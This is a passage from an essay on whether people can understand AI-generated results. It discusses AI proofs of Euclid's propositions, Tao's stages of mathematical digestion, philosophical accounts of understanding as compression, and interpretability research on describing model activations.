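Some what-if questions already have answers. According to McBurnett, the company Axiom extended the method within ten days to versions of the hypothesis for whole families of other number systems, although the result still assumes three published theorems. Handling similar cases is one of Hills's tests of understanding. But if AI systems did most of that work too, the extension may show little about what people have grasped.

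### How AI systems prove Euclid's theorems

AI systems may tend to write proofs in a way that hides the important lemmas. Li and colleagues looked for a characteristic style in a much simpler setting, Euclid's *Elements*, which proves 465 propositions in order, each from definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions. They had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. They gave the models each proposition's statement and everything its proof could cite, but not Euclid's proof.

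The researchers then compared what each proof cited. They measured the similarity of two proofs by dividing the number of items both cite by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C, and another cites B, C, D and E, they share two items out of five, so their similarity is 0.4. The average similarity was about 0.68 between one run of Opus and another, and about 0.37 between Opus and Euclid, in Thomas Heath's English edition.

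About 40 percent of the AI systems' citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 percent of Euclid's. When the systems cited earlier propositions, they tended to choose more distant ones than Euclid did. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". Similarly, a proof that √2 is irrational could start from the basic rules of arithmetic and never mention that factorisation into primes is unique. It would be just as valid, but a reader would be less likely to notice that unique factorisation also shows that √8 is irrational.

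The difference is smaller than the two averages suggest, because the instructions told the models to list everything they used, while Euclid often leaves his basic assumptions unstated. In about 68 percent of cases, Opus followed the same path as Euclid and differed only in how much detail it cited. In about another 5 percent, it matched him exactly. The 0.68 average also compares a model with itself, but Li and colleagues report that proofs by different models were generally closer to one another than to Euclid's.

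Opus found a different route in the remaining 27 percent of cases. It did so for 10 percent of the propositions with the shortest human proofs and 69 percent of those with the longest. Of the newer models, Fable departed from Euclid's route for 34 propositions and GPT-6 Astra for 161.

These results make it harder to say what a theorem depends on. If two correct proofs of a proposition use different earlier results, neither set of results can be *the* set of facts that make it true. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks have the same problem when several circuits pass every test. Mathematicians deal with this by comparing proofs, as we did with 8, and keeping the one that shows the most about other cases. The comparison takes a lot of work after the theorem is certain.

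### From the first proof to the right one

The mathematician Terence Tao has tried to describe that work. In an essay based on a lecture from the summer of 2026, Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, starts from the simple aim of solving as many open problems as possible and keeps finding that it leaves something out. He ends with five stages:

1. Somebody generates a proof.
2. Somebody verifies it.
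3. Somebody explains it clearly enough for other mathematicians to follow.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use its ideas in their own work.
5. The result becomes part of the standard theory, in its natural generality and with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Tao thinks the last stage is the slowest and the most valuable. The irrationality of √2 went through it long ago. Students now learn it as one case of a rule about all whole numbers, which itself follows from unique factorisation.

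AI systems have mostly sped up the first two stages. Tao expects verified proofs to accumulate faster than people can explain them, and he warned of a verified proof of a major result that nobody understands well enough to explain. Such a proof appeared three months after he published the essay.

AI systems may get better at the third stage as well. At present, Tao says, they often dwell on trivial points and hurry past the new ideas. But he also thinks that an explanation can be *too* smooth. When a human author finds part of a proof difficult, it usually shows in the writing, perhaps as an unusually careful lemma, an apology, or a sudden change of notation. Readers can use these signs to see where to slow down. If an AI system removes them, the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, and the text is harder to learn from even though it is easy to read.

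A smoothly written version of the proof that √2 is irrational would cover the third step in half a line, since nobody doubts that the square of an odd number is odd. A reader would agree with every word and still not know why the proof fails when 2 is replaced by 4. The illusion of explanatory depth would also arise in mathematics this way, because a reader who never gets stuck has no reason to think that she has missed anything.

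Tao's own example of successful digestion is his reading of Jean Bourgain's notoriously hard papers. He reproduces a page from a 1991 paper that he covered with frustrated notes when he was young. He struggled through such papers until he understood how Bourgain thought, and later he looked forward to reading them. He gained a way of approaching new problems that none of the theorems stated. He could learn this partly because the papers came from a person whose habits of thought carried over from one paper to the next. It is still unclear whether readers can learn something similar from proofs written by AI systems, though the Euclid study suggests that the systems have stable habits to learn.

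The Riemann proof got through Tao's second stage in a day and is now somewhere in the third. Besides Rubinstein's guide, a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, drafted by Claude under his direction, states exactly which steps it takes on trust. Rubinstein's guide also works through the simplest case of the construction in full. This may be the more useful part for a reader who wants to understand the proof, because she can change something in a small case and see what fails.

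## Whether some conclusions are too complex for anyone to understand

The second proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far shorter than the first, and people may well shorten it further. But some conclusions may have no short explanation. If so, people might never understand them, however patient they are and however well an AI system teaches them.

### The case for a limit

One argument for such a limit has three premises and a conclusion:

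1. To understand why something is so, a person needs a model of what it depends on that she can hold in her mind and use.
2. Some things depend on a great many factors, and the effect of each factor depends on the others.
3. For some of these things, no model small enough for a person to hold is accurate enough.
4. So no explanation, however good, could make anyone understand them.

An invented example shows how quickly a model can grow. Suppose a patient's risk of a disease depends on 20 genetic variants, each of which she either has or lacks. In the simplest case, each variant adds the same amount to her risk whatever other variants she has. Her doctor then needs only 21 numbers: the risk for someone with no variants and the amount each variant adds.

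Now suppose the variants also interact in pairs. Variant A alone adds 2 points to the risk and variant B alone adds 3, but together they add 12 instead of 5. The doctor needs a correction of 7 for this pair, and there are 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs, which brings the original 21 numbers to 211. Few doctors could memorise them, but they would fit on a sheet of paper.

In the worst case, every combination of variants has its own risk, which nobody could work out from the risks of other combinations. Twenty variants, each present or absent, have 2²⁰ combinations, so the doctor now needs 1,048,576 numbers. With 40 variants, she would need 821 numbers to cover the pairs and more than a trillion to cover every combination.

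An AI system could store the whole table and be right about every patient. But a doctor who consulted it would understand no more than the gardener with his giant table of plant heights.

### What a person can hold and use

Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* gives the best reason to think a model has to be small. He thinks that understanding something means having a small core of information about it and being able to generate the details from that core when needed. For example, few people can recite the first 50 Fibonacci numbers, but anyone who knows that each is the sum of the two before it can work them out. A student Wilkenfeld knew memorised an entire proof for a logic exam. If he had forgotten one step, he would have been lost, whereas a logician remembers roughly how the proof goes and rebuilds the rest.

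On this account, one person understands something better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate core. The core also has to be in a form people can use. A computer might shrink the doctor's table by exploiting repeated strings of digits, but the doctor couldn't unpack the result in her head. *Compressing Graphs* combines this idea with the view that understanding has a structure, like a diagram of how things are connected, and proposes that people understand by compressing the diagram.

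The details don't have to fit in a person's head, even if the core does. Wilkenfeld considers the worry that, on his account, scientists who need computers don't understand their subjects. He replies that a scientist whose computer has just frozen still knows what kind of result to expect, how to get the exact result once the computer works again, and what her earlier calculations showed. Similarly, the doctor could draw a dot on paper for each of the 20 variants and connect the pairs that interact strongly. If only five of the 190 corrections were large, she would see them at a glance and could probably remember them.

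Dividing the work also helps, but only with some problems. Ten doctors could share the 211 numbers, and each could explain her part of a patient's risk, because the total is the sum of the parts. If a thousand doctors shared the full table, each would have to learn about 1,049 rows. To say what a patient's risk would have been without variant A, a doctor would often have to ask the colleague who had learned that row, and neither could say why the two numbers differed.

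In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) argues that computers have taken science beyond what any group of people can follow. He calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person if she doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to justifying its result. What is relevant can vary, since one mathematician may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. The process is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she could not know all of this. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because their calculations are so fast and complex. In *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, Buijsman and Durán (2024) apply his definition of opacity to neural networks, the largest of which have trillions of weights.

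But opacity in this sense is a property of a process, and another process may reach the same result. Suppose a computer adds up all the whole numbers from 1 to a billion, one at a time. Nobody could follow every addition. But a ten-year-old can understand a shorter method, which pairs 1 with 1,000,000,000, 2 with 999,999,999, and so on. This gives 500 million pairs that each add up to 1,000,000,001, so the total is 500,000,000,500,000,000.

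Humphreys accepts a similar point about simulations. If mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that scientists can now solve only by brute calculation, he says, the opacity would disappear. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* argues that opacity comes in degrees. So even if no human could follow a process, people might still be able to understand its result.

### How far the world can be compressed

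Most *possible* tables are too complex. Suppose the doctor's table records only whether each combination of variants causes the disease. It can be filled in 2 to the power of 1,048,576 ways. Fewer than 2 to the power of 1,000,000 descriptions use fewer than a million binary digits, so hardly any of the tables can have a description that short. If nature's tables were random, we could almost never shorten them by even 5 percent.

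In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make a similar calculation about AI systems. If a network has N possible internal states, there are 2 to the power of N ways to sort them into two groups, and most of these groupings have no compact description. But Pierucci and colleagues point out that the network doesn't use most of them either. We have to examine real networks to find out which groupings they use, just as we have to examine real diseases to find out how genes combine.

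There is good evidence that natural phenomena are not like a random table, in which knowing a million rows would not help us predict the next one. So when an AI system keeps making correct predictions about new cases, some pattern must connect them to the cases it learned from. If a conclusion had no pattern behind it, an AI system could not reach it by reasoning any more easily than a person could, and someone would have to measure every case. A pattern that takes, say, 50,000 numbers to describe is more worrying, because an AI system could find and use it but a person could not hold it in mind.

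It is hard to tell how often this happens, because a system's size is a poor guide to the complexity of its subject. Buijsman and Durán discuss a network that imitated part of a climate model. It learned from examples generated by a physics-based model, so people already had an account of the processes involved. The network was very accurate under familiar conditions but failed when the sea surface was more than 4°C warmer. Its complexity came at least partly from how it had learned, and the human account covered more cases. Good predictions can also depend less on a deep pattern than they seem to. Some biologists think AlphaFold works so well because the library of known shapes for single protein domains, the units that make up proteins, is nearly complete. If so, few proteins are very different from the ones it learned from.

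Researchers have also tried to measure how much of a network's internal state fits into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe Claude's activations at a single point in a text, and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. They compared the second model's errors with those from always guessing the average activations. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the description has preserved 70 percent of the variation. Descriptions a few paragraphs long preserved 60 to 80 percent. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports 70 percent for Qwen, a different language model.

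These descriptions also carry some information about what a model will do. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the description suggested that Claude was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. This worked about half the time, and in those cases the second line usually ended in "mouse" or "house" instead.

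So much of what happens inside a network seems to fit into a few paragraphs. But the descriptions often contain false details, such as the name of a king the text never mentioned. The missing 20 to 40 percent could also include whatever matters most to a difficult conclusion. A high score doesn't guarantee that people can understand the description, because the score measures only whether another model can use it. And each description covers only one moment in what may be a very long chain of reasoning.

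### Leaving out the details

A person may not need the whole pattern. Suppose the patient's risk depends only on *how many* of the 20 variants she has, and rises steeply once she has 12. The effect of each variant then depends on all the others, since a twelfth variant raises the risk far more than a second does. But the doctor again needs only 21 numbers, the risk for each count from 0 to 20.

Woodward (2021), in *Explanatory autonomy*, calls this *conditional irrelevance*. It nearly holds for a gas, because the molecules affect the gas's large-scale behaviour nearly always through a few quantities such as temperature. *Autonomy generalised* extends the idea to cases where a coarse variable makes only some of the details irrelevant.

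Woodward had earlier argued that coarse explanations can be better than fine ones. In one of his examples, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red sees a scarlet target and pecks. "Because the target was red" seems a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", and Woodward's reason was that a cause should be just specific enough for its effect. If we compare scarlet with everything that isn't scarlet, we wrongly conclude that the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at a crimson target.

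Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, replies that we could compare scarlet with cyan, a greenish blue. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so this contrast fits the effect as neatly as red and not red. Woodward could insist that a good variable has to cover every possibility. But suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its brain. By that standard, the best explanation is that it saw something red *or* one of these other things happened. Similarly, an ecologist explaining why there are so few rabbits would have to say that there were a lot of foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza, which covers every possibility but tells us little about what actually happened.

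Franklin-Hall concludes that Woodward needs a further restriction on which variables an explanation can use. She considers allowing only variables that pick out natural divisions in the world, or preferring those that people can control, but has doubts about both.

Woodward accepts that his earlier definition was inadequate, but he thinks the pigeon's colour target and the tickling should be separate variables, because an experimenter can change either one without changing the other. A blindfold would stop the pigeon from responding to red but not to tickling. If we combine the two into one variable, we can no longer express this difference, so we can answer fewer what-if questions.

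He also denies that a theory of all the fine details always answers more of these questions. In his view, an explanation has to display its answers, not just imply them in principle. Richard Feynman helped create the theory that describes how electrons behave, from which superconductivity presumably follows. But in the 1950s Feynman said he did not understand why superconductivity occurred, and other physicists later won a Nobel Prize for showing what it depends on.

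This dispute matters more for Woodward's theory than for the argument about complexity. He now claims only that a coarse explanation can be *no worse* than a fine one that somebody could actually give, which is enough to show that a small model can be accurate. But whether the model is accurate enough depends on the question. Knowing a gas's temperature helps us predict its pressure, but not where a particular molecule will be in a minute. Similarly, a doctor might understand why a drug harms about one patient in a thousand, but not why it harmed a particular patient.

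Somebody also has to find the right coarse variable. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that could track every molecule in a glass of water. It would give us only a mountain of computer tape, and Weinberg asked how we would ever recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

### Time, memory and missing concepts

People can fail to understand something because they lack time, memory or concepts, and different things help in each case. Time is the problem when an argument has too many steps, even if each is easy. Someone reading the first Riemann proof at ten seconds a line, for 2,000 hours a year, would take about 24 years to finish it. A summary or a large enough group of readers might help.

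A person might instead have time to go through every step but be unable to keep enough of them in mind at once to see how they fit together. This is a limit of memory, which notes and diagrams can extend.

When people lack a concept, even a short explanation may be useless to them. Someone who has never heard of prime numbers would find it hard even to state why the square root of 8 is irrational, though the explanation takes only a couple of sentences with that concept. New concepts can also make up for a poor memory, since a person who has learned to count variants no longer needs to remember a million rows.

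Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for the concepts that AI systems have and humans lack. They allow that it might always be possible to describe such a concept at length in ordinary words. But someone who had to describe a house every time she mentioned one would find it hard to talk about houses, and harder still to come up with "houseboat". They also think that people can learn a new concept only if it is close enough to what they already know, and they cite the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero as an example.

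Their own experiment mostly did the reverse, teaching a language model new words for human ideas, such as how long or how varied its answers should be. The words changed its answers as intended. They also made a word for the model's own idea of a good answer, which people can use to get examples of what it prefers. The word could help someone work out what that idea is, but she would still have to learn it from the examples.

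Pierucci and colleagues consider a more extreme possibility, that a model might use a distinction that matches no human concept. They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that does not resolve as expected, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. "A surprise that makes you revise what came before" roughly describes what these share, but the feature might respond to something more precise. They have not found a confirmed example, but they note that researchers usually search a model for concepts they can already name, and so would probably have missed most such distinctions.

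Even if nobody can translate a concept now, somebody may be able to later. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) treats recognizing that two concepts are equivalent as the act of a particular translator with limited time and ability. That translator judges what a good translation should preserve by the standards of its own language. So failing to translate a concept within a year is weak evidence that nobody ever could.

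Teaching experiments have the same limitation. They can disprove a claim that people cannot understand something, but can hardly prove it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that the strongest test of whether an AI system can explain a discovery is whether scientists can then solve problems, make predictions or design experiments that they couldn't before. Passing this test shows that the discovery was not beyond them. They might fail because nobody could have learned it, but also because the lesson was bad or because they lacked some background that another year of study would have given them.

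### Understanding part of the answer

Even if the argument is right about some conclusions, it shows only that nobody could understand them *fully*. Suppose the patient's risk depends on all 211 numbers. A doctor can still answer some what-if questions with much less information, as the table shows.

| What the doctor knows | What she can answer | What she can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every extra variant raises the risk | Would this patient be at greater risk if she also had A? | How much greater would the risk be? |
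| The 21 numbers for the simplest case | How much would A add for someone with no other variants? | How much would A add for someone who has B? |
| Those 21 numbers and the five largest corrections | Roughly how much would A add for someone who has B? | How much do all the small corrections add up to for someone with 15 variants? |
| How to look up a risk in a complete table | What is the risk for this exact combination? | Which changes would matter most, without checking many more rows? |

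People already get by with this sort of understanding. Wilkenfeld says he can be fairly confident about what will happen to oil prices when a hurricane hits the Gulf Coast, because he knows a few principles of supply and demand. He can't say what the price will be next Tuesday, but he doesn't need a model of the whole economy to predict which way it will move.

An engineer who found one of Pierucci and colleagues' untranslatable features would have a different kind of partial understanding. She could learn which texts activate it, which other features are similar, and what the model does when she suppresses it. Pierucci and colleagues think this would count as understanding the feature to some extent, even without a translation. She could answer what-if questions about changes she had tested, but she might not know whether a new poem or contract would activate the feature. Hills would say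 that she had not yet grasped what activates it.

It also helps to know the limits of one's understanding. A doctor who knows only the separate effects will say that A adds 2 points for a patient who already has B, when it adds 9. If she knows that some variants interact, even without knowing which, she can at least tell the patient that the true figure might be quite different.
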